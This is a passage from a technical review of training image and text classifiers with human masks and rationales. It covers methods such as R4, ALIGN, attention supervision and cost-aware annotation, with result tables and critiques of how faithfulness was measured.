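Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the paper offers three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 follows gradients to search for a bad change. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 calculates an upper bound on the maximum by tracking the range of values each layer could produce. If the bound is small, no permitted change to the irrelevant region can alter the prediction or its gradient by much.

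The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on the group of test examples where it did worst. The first three datasets contain planted shortcuts, either a patch in the corner of each image or the word "spielberg" in positive film reviews and "jonah" in negative ones. IBP-Ex is an earlier method that limits how much the prediction can change.

| Dataset | No masks | RRR | IBP-Ex with RRR | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
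|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with a patch | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews with a planted name | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Skin cancer photographs | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Some of these scores vary widely between runs, with standard deviations above 10 points for several methods on the film reviews and the plant leaves. Cert-R4's advantage is clearer on the two patch datasets.

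These tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than overlap scores do, because they show whether the network still depends on a feature that people marked as irrelevant. On photographs from Salient ImageNet, Ghitu and colleagues also compared how sensitive the network was to changes in the main object and in the irrelevant regions. This score rose from 48.5 without masks to 51.6 with RRR and 68.5 with Adv-R4. Ghitu and colleagues did not apply deletion tests to the explanations, and their film-review experiments penalised gradients on word vectors, not attention weights. They also note that removing one shortcut can lead a network to rely more on another.

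### Quality and quantity of masks

Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of masks and their errors separately. When they removed masks but kept all the images, the worst-group accuracy of Cert-R4 on the digits hardly changed until no masks were left, while that of RRR and IBP-Ex fell quickly. When they reduced the images and masks together, Cert-R4 lost less than 10 per cent accuracy on both patch datasets.

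They then damaged the masks in four ways: moving them far from the patch, shifting them slightly, shrinking them, and enlarging them. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, and shrinking them did very little. Moving the masks, whether slightly or far, also lowered accuracy, particularly on the skin images, where the masks are large. The researchers conclude that people who use such methods should focus more on the quality of masks than on their number.

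Because these masks mark what is irrelevant, enlarging one trains the network to ignore part of the object. This is equivalent to omitting a relevant region from a rationale, so the result agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that omissions do more damage than additions. Shrinking a mask merely leaves part of the shortcut unpenalized. Friedrich and colleagues likewise found that marking only half of the planted square hardly reduced the benefit of a gradient penalty on digits.

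The advice about quantity may depend on the shortcut. The planted patches look alike across pictures, so a network can learn from a few masks to ignore them. In most text, the reason for a label differs from one example to the next, so leaving out a rationale probably loses more information.

### Learning a mask instead of trusting one

In 2026, Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, proposed avoiding noisy masks by learning new ones. Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network, the masker, alongside an image classifier. The masker looks for a region from which the classifier can predict the correct label, and whose removal leaves it unable to do so. For a mask M and picture x, it tries to bring this difference close to 1:

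p(label, from x × M) − p(label, from x × (1 − M))

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from the selected region and 0.3 from the remainder, the difference is 0.6 and the squared-error loss is 0.16. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier is then trained to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask, and training alternates between the two networks.

ALIGN uses no human marks, so it can't reproduce an annotator's mistakes, but it can reproduce the classifier's. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, the most useful mask may cover the grass. Matching the saliency map to that mask would produce an explanation that is faithful but not plausible.

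Hong and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on eight image collections, comparing ALIGN with a version that lacked the saliency loss. Taking lower sufficiency as better, as in *ERASER*, the full method improved sufficiency on five of the eight collections and comprehensiveness on five. On one set of wildlife photographs, comprehensiveness rose from 31.2 to 51.7, but on another it fell from 60.6 to 44.3. These results are weak support for greater faithfulness, especially since the masker's objective closely resembles the two tests. Classification accuracy improved more consistently, and ALIGN was more accurate than all six competing methods on six of the eight collections.

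The same experiments show that fixed masks can lower accuracy. One version used masks from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects without any information about the classification task. Hong and colleagues write that these masks improved performance, but on six of the eight collections accuracy was lower than without any saliency loss. Another version used the brightness of each pixel as the mask. It was more accurate than the version with object outlines on six collections, so here too an accuracy gain does not show that the content of a mask was useful.

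### Comparing the methods

The methods are designed for different sources of error, so choosing one requires knowing what is wrong with the labels. For instance, RES suits rough outlines but cannot detect a careless annotator, while MAGI and MARTA need marks from several people. The evidence in the table is also mostly indirect for attention weights, because only MARTA trains them. The most direct tests of what a model relies on come from R4, which penalises gradients.

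| Method | Assumed problem | Explanation trained | Remedy | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIA, HAICS | None | Saliency map | None | Accuracy, overlap with human masks |
| RES | Rough boundaries, missing regions | Saliency map | Tolerance, blurring, no penalty on unmarked pixels | Accuracy, overlap with human masks, human ratings |
| MAGI | Several noisy annotators, missing masks | Saliency map | Generated masks and a weight for each annotator | Accuracy, quality of the repaired masks |
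| MARTA | Unreliable crowd workers | Attention weights | Joint estimation of reliability | Accuracy, quality of explanations |
| DUE | Errors between marked slices | Saliency map | Marks weighted by uncertainty | Accuracy, quality of explanations |
| Carton and colleagues | Omissions, unhelpful rationales | Selector's mask | Extra weight on marked words, filtering | Accuracy, agreement with human rationales |
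| R4 | Unstable gradients | Input gradients | Penalty on the worst nearby gradient | Accuracy when shortcuts fail, sensitivity to irrelevant features |
| ALIGN | Masks unsuited to the task | Saliency map | Masks learned with the classifier | Accuracy, comprehensiveness, sufficiency |

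## How the number of labels affects faithfulness

As a model trains on more human rationales, its accuracy and the plausibility and faithfulness of its attention can improve at different rates, or one can improve while another doesn't. Most published learning curves show accuracy or plausibility. In 2019, Zhong and colleagues also measured faithfulness, training models with none, some and all of a corpus's rationales.

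### The network and the two corpora

Their task is to work out how one thing in a sentence relates to another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the source is "Socialized medicine", the target is "Medicare", and the rationale is "hurt". For each training run, the GFBF corpus has about 300 examples in which the source helps the target and about 400 in which it harms the target. MPQA has about 800 positive, 900 neutral and 750 negative attitudes. Both corpora also contain unrelated pairs, about 2,300 in GFBF and 17,000 in MPQA. Only one of the task's two versions includes these pairs.

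The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network, that reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector h_i for each word. A single attention layer then gives word i the score

u_i = v · tanh(W_h h_i + W_q h_q + W_s s_i + W_t t_i)

Here h_q is the LSTM's final state, which summarises the sentence, and s_i and t_i encode how far word i is from the source and the target. The learned parameters are v and the four matrices W. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the classifier receives only the weighted average of the word vectors.

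Two details of the training affect the faithfulness test. First, a placeholder replaces the source and target words, so the network's input never contains "Medicare". Second, training replaces 6 per cent of words at random with an "unknown word" token. The test uses the same token to find the most influential word, so its altered sentences resemble this network's training data more closely than sentences with deleted words resemble the training data of most models.

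### Training on a fraction of the rationales

To imitate a small annotation budget, Zhong and colleagues kept a random fraction γ of the rationales and left the labels alone. The loss for each example was then:

- L_class + λ L_align / γ, if the pair has a relation and its rationale is in the sample
- L_class, if the pair has a relation but its rationale is not in the sample
- L_class + λ L_align, if the pair has no relation

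Zhong and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so with γ = 0.13 each remaining rationale has a weight of 0.3 / 0.13 = 2.3.

Pairs with no relation get an even target, which requires no annotator. A network trained with "100 rationales" may therefore also have learned from thousands of these automatic targets. The paper doesn't state which version of the task its faithfulness scores come from, so the automatic targets could account for some of the difference between no rationales and 100.

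### Three curves on GFBF

The table gives the results on GFBF. As before, probes-needed is the number of words a reader must check, in order of attention, to reach a marked word (for plausibility) or the most influential word (for faithfulness).

| Measure | No rationales | 100 rationales | All rationales | Share of the full gain from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F-score) | 60.4 | about 63 | 65.4 | about 50% |
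| Plausibility (probes-needed) | 8.00 | 1.73 | 1.55 | 97% |
| Faithfulness, correct predictions (probes-needed) | 8.46 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 99% |
| Faithfulness, wrong predictions (probes-needed) | 8.71 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 91% |

With 100 rationales, attention was almost as faithful as it would become, but classification had improved only about half as much as it eventually would. A team that kept collecting rationales until accuracy levelled off would have collected many more than faithfulness required. For correct predictions, the share of attention above the most influential word followed the same pattern, falling from 0.78 to 0.12 and then to 0.10.

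The rationales after the first hundred mostly helped with wrong predictions, where probes-needed fell by another 0.56, compared with 0.04 for correct ones. Developers most need faithful explanations for wrong predictions, so the extra rationales may be more useful than the average suggests. But the paper doesn't report the spread of these scores, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

According to the text, 100 rationales are 7 per cent of GFBF's total, but in the figure 50 rationales are 7 per cent and 100 are 13 per cent. The figure must be right, because 100 out of roughly 700 to 750 is 13 or 14 per cent. If the percentage in the text refers to the point plotted at 7 per cent, the gain of about 2.5 points reported for 100 rationales may have come from only 50.

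Zhong and colleagues plotted classification performance at 50, 100, 200 and 400 rationales, and each additional rationale helped less than the one before. They measured faithfulness only at zero, 100 and the full set. Faithfulness levels off somewhere before 100 rationales, but it is unknown whether 20 would have been enough.

### Why so few rationales were enough

Without rationales, attention often fell on the target, such as "Medicare" in the example. The network receives only a placeholder there, so the vector at that position must get its evidence from neighbouring words such as "hurt". Replacing the placeholder with the "unknown word" token should change little, so the target can almost never be the most influential word in the test, and attention on it is almost certain to score badly.

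This suggests that the rationales taught the network to attend to the word that links the source and target instead of to the target itself. That lesson is simple enough that a hundred examples could plausibly teach it. Faithfulness may have improved because attention moved to a word the network was already using, without much change in how it made its predictions. That would still help readers of the attention weights.

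Zhong and colleagues also report that untrained attention was systematically wrong on some of the five splits of the data, so the average of 8.46 may combine good training runs with failed ones. Random words can raise the accuracy of a failing classifier on a small dataset, and the study did not include them as a control. It compared attention supervision with a network that used the same rationales to predict which words people would mark. On GFBF pairs with a known relation, accuracy was 80.4 per cent without rationales, 85.1 per cent with the network that predicted rationales, and 88.7 per cent with attention supervision.

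The few rationales worked only when the network was also trained on many ordinary labels. A network trained on just 200 examples, all with rationales, did worse than one trained on every example with rationales for only 50 (GFBF) or 100 (MPQA) of them.

### Plausible but unfaithful attention on MPQA

On MPQA, as on GFBF, both classification and the match between attention and human marks improved with the number of rationales, with diminishing returns. With all the rationales, accuracy on pairs with a known relation rose from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent. Crowd workers found the trained attention sensible 93.3 per cent of the time and the untrained attention 87.9 per cent. When they compared the two, they preferred the trained attention in 34.7 per cent of cases and the untrained in 18.0 per cent, with the rest tied.

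The trained attention was nevertheless a poor guide to the prediction. A reader would need 16.98 probes to reach the most influential word, and the words probed before it would hold 0.688 of the attention. The accuracy and plausibility curves alone gave no reason to expect such different results from the two corpora.

The paper gives no faithfulness score for untrained attention on MPQA or for intermediate numbers of rationales. The full set of about 2,450 rationales did not make attention faithful, but without those scores we can't tell whether supervision made it more or less faithful.

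Zhong and colleagues suspect that MPQA's long rationales are the problem. They average more than four words, compared with fewer than two on GFBF. In one sentence about China, the rationale is "dissatisfaction over", so the alignment loss trains the model to put half of its attention on "over". Zhong and colleagues suggest marking only the smallest set of words that determines the sentiment, but they did not test this separately, for example by shortening MPQA's rationales and retraining.

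Superfluous words in the rationales can't easily explain the whole result. If attention followed the rationales closely and the most influential word were always among the marked ones, probes-needed could not exceed the number of marked words. The average was almost 17, so either the most influential word was often outside the rationale, or attention on new sentences was much more scattered than the human marks.

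The test may also suit MPQA less well. One rationale in the corpus is "has no greater desire than", where the meaning depends on several words together. Replacing any one of them may change the prediction only slightly, in which case the choice of "most influential word" is nearly arbitrary. Replacing the whole phrase would show whether the network relied on it. The network was also wrong more often on MPQA, and its attention on GFBF was less faithful when its predictions were wrong.

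### Why transformers may need more than labels

The LSTM's classifier receives only the attention-weighted mixture, so moving attention from "Medicare" to "hurt" changes its entire input. The LSTM lacks BERT's extra route through the classification token's previous vector. It can still carry information between word positions before the attention layer, but it has to learn how from a few thousand examples, whereas BERT's many layers already learned to mix information between words during pretraining.

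More rationales would probably not stop a transformer from using the extra route. Ferreira and colleagues had rationales for all 6,920 of their training sentences, about nine times as many as GFBF has, yet supervision barely changed which words their model relied on. Faithfulness was limited because the loss could reach only part of the network, and adding rationales doesn't change which part it reaches.

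The MPQA result shows that a single attention layer doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. It also didn't help much on hate speech, where Mathew and colleagues supervised a recurrent network with attention. In the scores that Eilertsen and colleagues reproduce, supervision hardly changed the comprehensiveness of the network's attention, while the comprehensiveness of LIME on the same network rose from 0.308 to 0.343. The gap between attention and LIME doubled, although thousands of posts had rationales. The success on GFBF may therefore depend as much on its short rationales and simple sentences as on the LSTM. Training an LSTM and a transformer on the same corpus, with the same numbers of rationales and the same faithfulness test, would separate these explanations.

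### Accuracy and plausibility curves for transformers

Joshi and colleagues also varied the share of film reviews with rationales. In this experiment they supervised only gradient-based attribution, not attention weights, and measured accuracy. The table gives the accuracy in per cent when they chose the reviews at random.

| Texts with rationales | Short film reviews (in-domain) | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
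|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 5% | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| 15% | 94.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| 50% | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Out-of-domain accuracy rose with 5 per cent of the rationales, fell below the level without rationales at 15 per cent, and was highest with all of them. Joshi and colleagues call the advantage of 5 per cent over 15 and 50 counterintuitive. This may be due to chance, since they averaged over only three seeds and the standard deviation on long film reviews ranged from 1.3 to 6.8 points. In separate tests of language skills, such as handling negation or names, only the full set of rationales beat training without any.

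Explanations can be plausible, meaning that they match the words people marked, even when few training examples have human rationales. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the extractor, to score each word's importance alongside the transformer that classifies the text. They gave the extractor rationales for between 0.5 and 100 per cent of the short film reviews, and repeated the scarce ones so that every training batch contained some. On a ranking measure of overlap with human marks, the extractor scored about 0.75 with 0.5 per cent of the rationales and 0.83 to 0.86 with all of them. Integrated Gradients, which used no rationales, scored 0.48.

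That curve doesn't show faithfulness, but another of their experiments suggests that rationales contributed little to it. With every rationale available, they trained one extractor only to match the human marks. Its comprehensiveness was 0.142 and its sufficiency 0.255, hardly better than the 0.119 and 0.258 of Integrated Gradients. This is unsurprising, because the extractor was a separate network from the classifier and could learn which words people mark regardless of which words the classifier used. When Chan and colleagues added losses that reward comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the scores improved to 0.319 and 0.167. Those losses need no human marks, but they train the same quantities that the test measures. The result is consistent with *REFER*, which also used a learned extractor and found no clear relationship between faithfulness and the number of rationales.

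### Few boxes for images

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images, with bounding boxes for 1, 10 or 100 per cent of them. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, which takes less work to draw than an outline but includes some background. They supervised saliency maps and measured classification and localisation. Localisation is how well the map fits the box, so it is a form of plausibility.

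One of their losses, the Energy loss, is the negative of this share:

(positive saliency inside the box) / (positive saliency in the whole picture)

On a collection of everyday photographs, 1 per cent of the labels meant 25 pictures with boxes. The share of saliency inside the boxes still rose by as much as 23.0 points, while the F1 score for classification fell by 0.3. With 10 per cent of the boxes, localisation was about as good as with all of them. As in the text experiments, the researchers had to compensate for the missing labels, here by multiplying λ by 100 for the Energy loss. They also used boxes on validation pictures to choose which trained networks to report, so they needed more than 25 boxed pictures in total.

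The localisation result is somewhat better evidence about faithfulness than it would be for an attention map, because the network in this experiment, B-cos, gives each label a score that is exactly the sum of the contributions shown in the saliency map. Each contribution is a pixel's value times a weight, but the network computes those weights from the whole picture. Suppose a bird's pixels contribute 3 to the label "waterbird" over water and only 1 over land. All the saliency could lie on the bird in both pictures, even though the background changed the prediction.

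A test with misleading backgrounds gives more direct evidence of what the networks used. Rao and colleagues trained on pictures in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, with boxes for a random 1 per cent of the pictures. They then tested on all four combinations of bird and background. The B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 43.4 per cent to 56.1 with the Energy loss and to 51.1 with a loss based on absolute error. A few boxes reduced its reliance on the background, but it still misclassified almost half of these birds. With the same number of boxes, an ordinary ResNet-50 improved from 53.7 to 60.7 per cent when the Energy loss was applied to explanations at its final layer, but fell to 47.9 when the loss was applied to explanations at the input pixels.

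These experiments give accuracy at a single label count, so they don't show how reliance on the shortcut changes with the number of labels. The closest evidence comes from Ghitu and colleagues, whose method kept its accuracy on digits with a planted patch until almost no masks were left. Gao and colleagues found that RES stayed more accurate than an unsupervised network with as few as 10 images. Neither study plots the faithfulness of the saliency maps.

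### Coarse boxes

Rao and colleagues also enlarged the boxes by 10, 25 and 50 per cent during training and measured localisation on the original boxes. Localisation stayed almost the same with the Energy loss but got steadily worse with the absolute-error loss as the boxes grew.

To see why, suppose a picture has 100 cells, a box covers 20 of them, and the object fills 12 of those. A saliency map has a value of 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. All its saliency is inside the box, so the Energy loss is at its minimum of −1. Making the box 50 per cent wider and taller expands it to 45 cells, but the Energy loss stays at −1. The absolute-error loss compares the map with the box at every cell, so it rises from 8/100 = 0.08 to 33/100 = 0.33. Training can reduce it only by spreading saliency over the background inside the box.

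The Energy loss tolerates boxes that are too large, but it would penalise evidence from any part of the object outside the box. It also allows the network to use any shortcut inside the box, such as the water that a large box around a bird may contain.

*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) applies a similar loss to chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. The loss penalises strong saliency outside the box for the relevant abnormality but does not constrain how saliency is distributed inside it. The share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 14 to 62.5 per cent in a convolutional network, and from 5–10 per cent to 40–57 per cent in three transformers. Average precision, a measure of classification performance, improved in three of the four networks and fell slightly in the other, with one training run each. The study varies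 the strength of the loss but does not test different numbers of boxes.

Faruqui and Dubey say that the better alignment isn't direct evidence of causal faithfulness. The transformers call for particular caution because their training treated Grad-CAM's coefficients, the output's sensitivities to the feature maps, as constants. The loss could therefore move a feature's activity into the box, but its gradient did not directly make the output less sensitive to features outside the box.

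Hundal and colleagues measured plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy separately. They used object outlines as labels instead of boxes, and compared them with rough regions proposed by another model, CLIP. For a vision transformer on photographs of pets, the overlap between saliency and the object was 80.2 per cent with outlines and 3.2 per cent with the rough regions. The outlines also produced more faithful maps across six kinds of network and three datasets. When the researchers removed pixels in order of saliency, confidence fell sooner with outlines, and the area under the confidence curve was 39 per cent lower. Yet accuracy was higher with outlines in only half of the 18 comparisons, so accuracy alone would not have shown that better labels had improved the explanations.

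## Choosing which labels to buy and using cheaper ones

A team with a small annotation budget has to decide which texts to annotate and how many people should annotate each one. It can also replace some human rationales with cheaper labels, such as word lists, eye movements or the output of a language model. Each way of saving money introduces its own errors.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team has $510 to spend on rationales for 1,440 long film reviews that already have labels. The annotators who marked film reviews for *ERASER* earned $8.50 an hour and took about five minutes per review. At those rates, the money buys 60 hours of work, or about 720 rationales. The team could have one person mark each of 720 reviews, or three people mark each of 240.

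The table compares the two choices, assuming that each annotator has an independent 80 per cent chance of marking a relevant word.

| | 720 reviews, marked once | 240 reviews, marked three times |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews with a rationale | 50% | 17% |
| Variance of the average mark on the word | 0.160 | 0.053 |
| Chance that the rationale omits the word (majority vote for three) | 20% | 10% |

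Three annotators therefore produce a better rationale for each review. But a network doesn't learn about "hate" from one review alone. If "hate" occurs in 5 per cent of reviews, both choices give 36 marks or omissions for it, spread over 36 reviews or only 12. Its importance also differs between reviews, since "I hate this movie" and "fans will hate to miss it" use it differently. Suppose the chance of a mark still averages 0.8 but now varies between reviews with a variance of 0.04. The variance of the overall average is then

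0.04 / (number of reviews) + 0.12 / (number of marking decisions)

This is 0.0044 for single marking and 0.0067 for triple marking. If the errors are independent and the network can learn across texts, single marking is better to buy for training.

Repeated marking is more useful for test data, for networks that memorise individual texts, and for methods such as MAGI and MARTA that compare annotators. A mixed plan could have 600 reviews marked once and 40 marked three times for the same $510, and the 40 could be used to measure how much the annotators disagree. None of these plans corrects an omission that all the annotators make.

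Two annotators may be a poor compromise, depending on how the team merges their marks. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it, so a word needs two marks when there are three annotators but only one when there are two. If each annotator has a 10 per cent chance of carelessly marking an irrelevant word, the word enters the merged rationale 2.8 per cent of the time with three annotators and 19 per cent of the time with two.

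The price of labels depends heavily on the texts. The figures for short film reviews come from Joshi and colleagues, who paid more than $16 an hour, so the cost for those reviews is a minimum. The other figures come from *ERASER*.

| Texts | Annotators | Minutes per rationale | Cost per rationale | Rationales for $510 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Crowd workers | 1.8 | $0.49 | 1,040 |
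| Long film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 5 | $0.71 | 720 |
| Passages for yes/no questions | Crowd workers | 21 | $1.50 | 340 |
| Medical articles | Medical professionals | 31 | $13 | 39 |

The price of rationales for yes/no questions is misleadingly low. The task took longer than the researchers expected, so the workers earned only about $4.30 an hour. At $8.50 an hour, the budget would buy 171 of these rationales.

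Setting up the annotation also takes time and effort. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) reports that crowd workers had trouble opening the annotation tool and understanding the task. After several attempts, the researchers instead instructed two students in person, and one researcher became the third annotator. The three annotators marked 104 examples over several weeks.

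### Rationales or more labels

A team could also spend the money on more labelled texts. In a timing study by Joshi and colleagues, crowd workers took 141 seconds on average to label a short review, 110 seconds to mark a rationale for a known label, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers then started with 1,000 labelled reviews, supervised gradient-based attribution, and compared how each kind of annotation affected accuracy.

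They report that 16 rationales, which take half an hour to collect, helped about as much as 615 labels, which take 24 hours. An effect that large from 16 rationales needs a control with random words, which the study lacks. With more annotation time, new labels did better than rationales. One test used pairs of original and altered reviews and counted a pair as a success only if the model got both right. The success rate was 71.8 per cent at the start, 77.1 after 48 hours of labels, and 78.7 after 48 hours of labels with rationales. For rationales alone, the published scores after 24 and 48 hours are identical, at 73.4 per cent. Forty-eight hours would have been enough for 1,556 rationales, but there were only 1,000 texts to mark.

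More labels can also make attention more plausible. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) trained models to identify the site of a cancer from medical reports. Adding more labelled reports gave word-level attention a high overlap with human rationales, similar to that from adding the rationales, but phrase-level attention reached only a medium overlap.

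Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asked people to explain their labels in a sentence, such as "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". A program turned each sentence into a rule and used the rules to label thousands of other texts. Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels. For finding married couples in news articles, the 30 explanations gave an F1 score of 50.1, compared with 15.9 for 60 labels and 41.8 for 3,000. Some of the labels the rules produce are wrong, because a rule that fits one sentence will mislabel others. The method also doesn't produce rationales for the texts it labels, so it provides nothing to train attention on.

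### Choosing the texts

Joshi and colleagues also tested alternatives to randomly choosing which texts to mark. They first trained a model without rationales and used it to rank the texts. One ranking started with texts in which even the highest-scoring words had low attribution scores. Another started with texts for which the model gave the correct label the lowest probability. The table gives accuracy on long film reviews, which was 89.8 per cent without rationales and 95.5 per cent with all of them.

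| Texts with rationales | Random choice | Lowest attribution scores | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4 | 96.5 | 93.2 |
| 15% | 86.2 | 95.3 | 83.7 |
| 50% | 89.8 | 93.5 | 76.7 |

Choosing texts with low attribution scores worked best here, but no ranking consistently beat random choice on tests of specific language skills. Choosing texts with low confidence did badly with larger budgets, though its standard deviation at 50 per cent was 19 points. This method may select texts with wrong labels, and therefore misleading rationales, because a good model gives those labels a low probability.

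*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that classify graphs. Its method ranks graphs by how uncertain the model's explanations are. An expert then marks a batch, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

*Learning to Select Like Humans* (2026) and *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) favour medical images for which the network's heat map disagrees with an expert's mask. Both need a mask for every image in advance to calculate the disagreement, so they don't reduce the number of rationales. The first method instead reduces the number of class labels needed, and the second is meant for collections that experts have already marked.

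### Correcting the features that matter

Heo, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process*, choose both the cases and the features within each case. Their main data are hospital check-ups covering four years, with 34 variables such as age, cholesterol and smoking. The network predicts whether a patient will develop a disease in the following year:

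prediction = h(Σ_t β_t (γ_t ⊙ v_t))

Here v_t is a linear embedding of the patient's variables in year t, ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item, and h is the output layer. The β_t are attention weights over the years, which sum to 1. Each value in γ_t scales one dimension of the embedding and lies between −1 and 1, so these values are not strictly attention weights.

Each round of correction has four steps:

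1. Rank the patients. One option is uncertainty: run the network many times with random variation and measure how much its prediction varies. The other is influence: estimate how much each training patient affects the loss on the validation patients the network predicts worst.
2. Rank each chosen patient's features. The most effective method was to set a feature's attention to zero and measure the change in the prediction.
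3. Show the attention to a human expert, who marks each feature as 1 ("attend"), 0 ("do not attend") or −1 ("I don't know").
4. Add the new masks to the earlier ones and recompute the attention.

The influence of a training patient u on a validation patient u′ is

−∇L(u′) · H⁻¹ ∇L(u)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives over the training set. This avoids retraining the network without each patient, but H is expensive to work with. On heart failure, ranking by uncertainty did just as well (0.661 against 0.659), so the cheaper method was sufficient.

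This example of step 2 uses only a 30-year-old smoker's latest check-up, which has a β of 0.5. The evidence column gives each feature's embedded value after the output layer has weighted it. The contributions add up to 1.0, which a logistic output turns into a risk of 0.73.

| Feature | γ | Evidence | Contribution (β × γ × evidence) | Risk with its attention off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
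| Age | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Smoking | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The physician sees age first and can correct its excessive weight. But smoking comes last because the network gives it too little attention, so a physician with time for only the top two features won't correct that error. Reviewing only the top features is therefore better at finding features with too much attention than those with too little. Physicians who reviewed one patient in the study found both kinds of error, with too much attention on age and cholesterol and too little on smoking.

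### Absorbing new masks without retraining

Retraining an attention layer on a few masks is slow and tends to overfit. The Neural Attention Process treats the masks as an input instead. A recurrent network turns the mask for each annotated patient k into a vector r_k, and the method averages these vectors:

r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k

The average determines the mean and variance of a random vector z. The attention network calculates β and γ from the patient's record and z. Heo and colleagues train the whole process on random subsets of the masks, so the attention network learns to adjust to whichever masks are in the average. Adding a mask later changes r̄ and z, and therefore the attention for every patient, without changing the network's parameters.

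Averaging 100 masks reduces the influence of one careless mask to a hundredth, but adding more masks doesn't remove the effect of a habit that all the physicians share. The experts also see the network's attention before they correct it, so they may accept weights they would not have chosen themselves.

The table gives the AUC of the disease predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Heart failure | Cerebral infarction | Cardiovascular disease |
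|---|---|---|---|
| No human masks | 0.607 | 0.639 | 0.602 |
| Random cases, Neural Attention Process | 0.641 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| Chosen cases, ordinary retraining | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.619 |
| Chosen cases, Neural Attention Process | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.637 |

On heart failure, one of the three diseases, 100 chosen examples gave about the same score as 400 random ones (0.641). Across all three, choosing the examples raised the final score by 0.009 to 0.022, about the same size as the standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03. Experts also responded faster when the method ranked the features for them.

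### A more direct link to the prediction

Heo and colleagues' network multiplies its attention into a linear embedding of the inputs before any recurrent layer has mixed the years, whereas BERT mixes information between words before the supervised layer. Someone who knows the embedding in Heo and colleagues' network can therefore calculate exactly how much of the weighted sum comes from smoking in 2011. They also keep the main network fixed while they update the attention. This should prevent the network from making up for lower attention on a feature by strengthening that feature's evidence, one way ordinary attention supervision could become unfaithful.

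However, recurrent networks calculate β and γ from the patient's whole record. Smoking could raise the attention on age, and the heat map would then show an increase in risk that depends on smoking as if it came from age alone. Switching off the attention on smoking would not reveal this, because smoking would still affect the other weights. A better test would delete smoking from the record and recompute everything.

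Heo and colleagues measured prediction performance, annotation time and retraining time, and examined one patient's attention in detail. They did not compare attention with deletion tests before and after the corrections, or vary the number of wrong masks. The model's design makes its attention more likely to be faithful than a transformer's, but whether human masks improve that faithfulness remains untested.

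### Marking a vocabulary once

Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, reduce the cost by marking words in a vocabulary instead of in each text. The long film reviews in their training data contain about 5 million words to mark, but only 124,000 different ones. In the experiments, the researchers marked no words by hand and instead used an existing sentiment dictionary or, for news posts, a program that finds names.

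A dictionary ignores context. In the restaurant review "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick", it might mark both "crowded" and "quick", though only "crowded" supports a negative label. Choi and colleagues try to correct such errors with a counterfactual test:

1. Train a network with the dictionary marks as attention targets, using a softmax in which each mark is multiplied by λ = 3.
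2. For each marked word in each text, set its attention to zero, rescale the other weights to sum to 1, and recompute the prediction.
3. If the prediction changes by less than 0.3, halve the word's mark.
4. Double λ, recalculate the targets and train again, for up to five rounds.

In the restaurant example, "crowded" and "quick" each start with a target of 0.41. Suppose that removing the attention on "crowded" changes the probability of "negative" by 0.40, while removing it from "quick" changes it by 0.10. The mark on "quick" falls to 0.5 and λ rises to 6, so the new targets are 0.93 for "crowded" and 0.05 for "quick". (The paper gives the factor for reducing marks as both 0.5 and 2.0. Only 0.5 has the intended effect, since 2.0 would weaken the words that passed the test.)

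The test can't add a word that the dictionary lacks, and it can remove correct marks as well as wrong ones. If the network relies on a shortcut and doesn't use "crowded", zeroing the attention on "crowded" changes nothing, so the method halves the human mark on that word even though the mark is correct.

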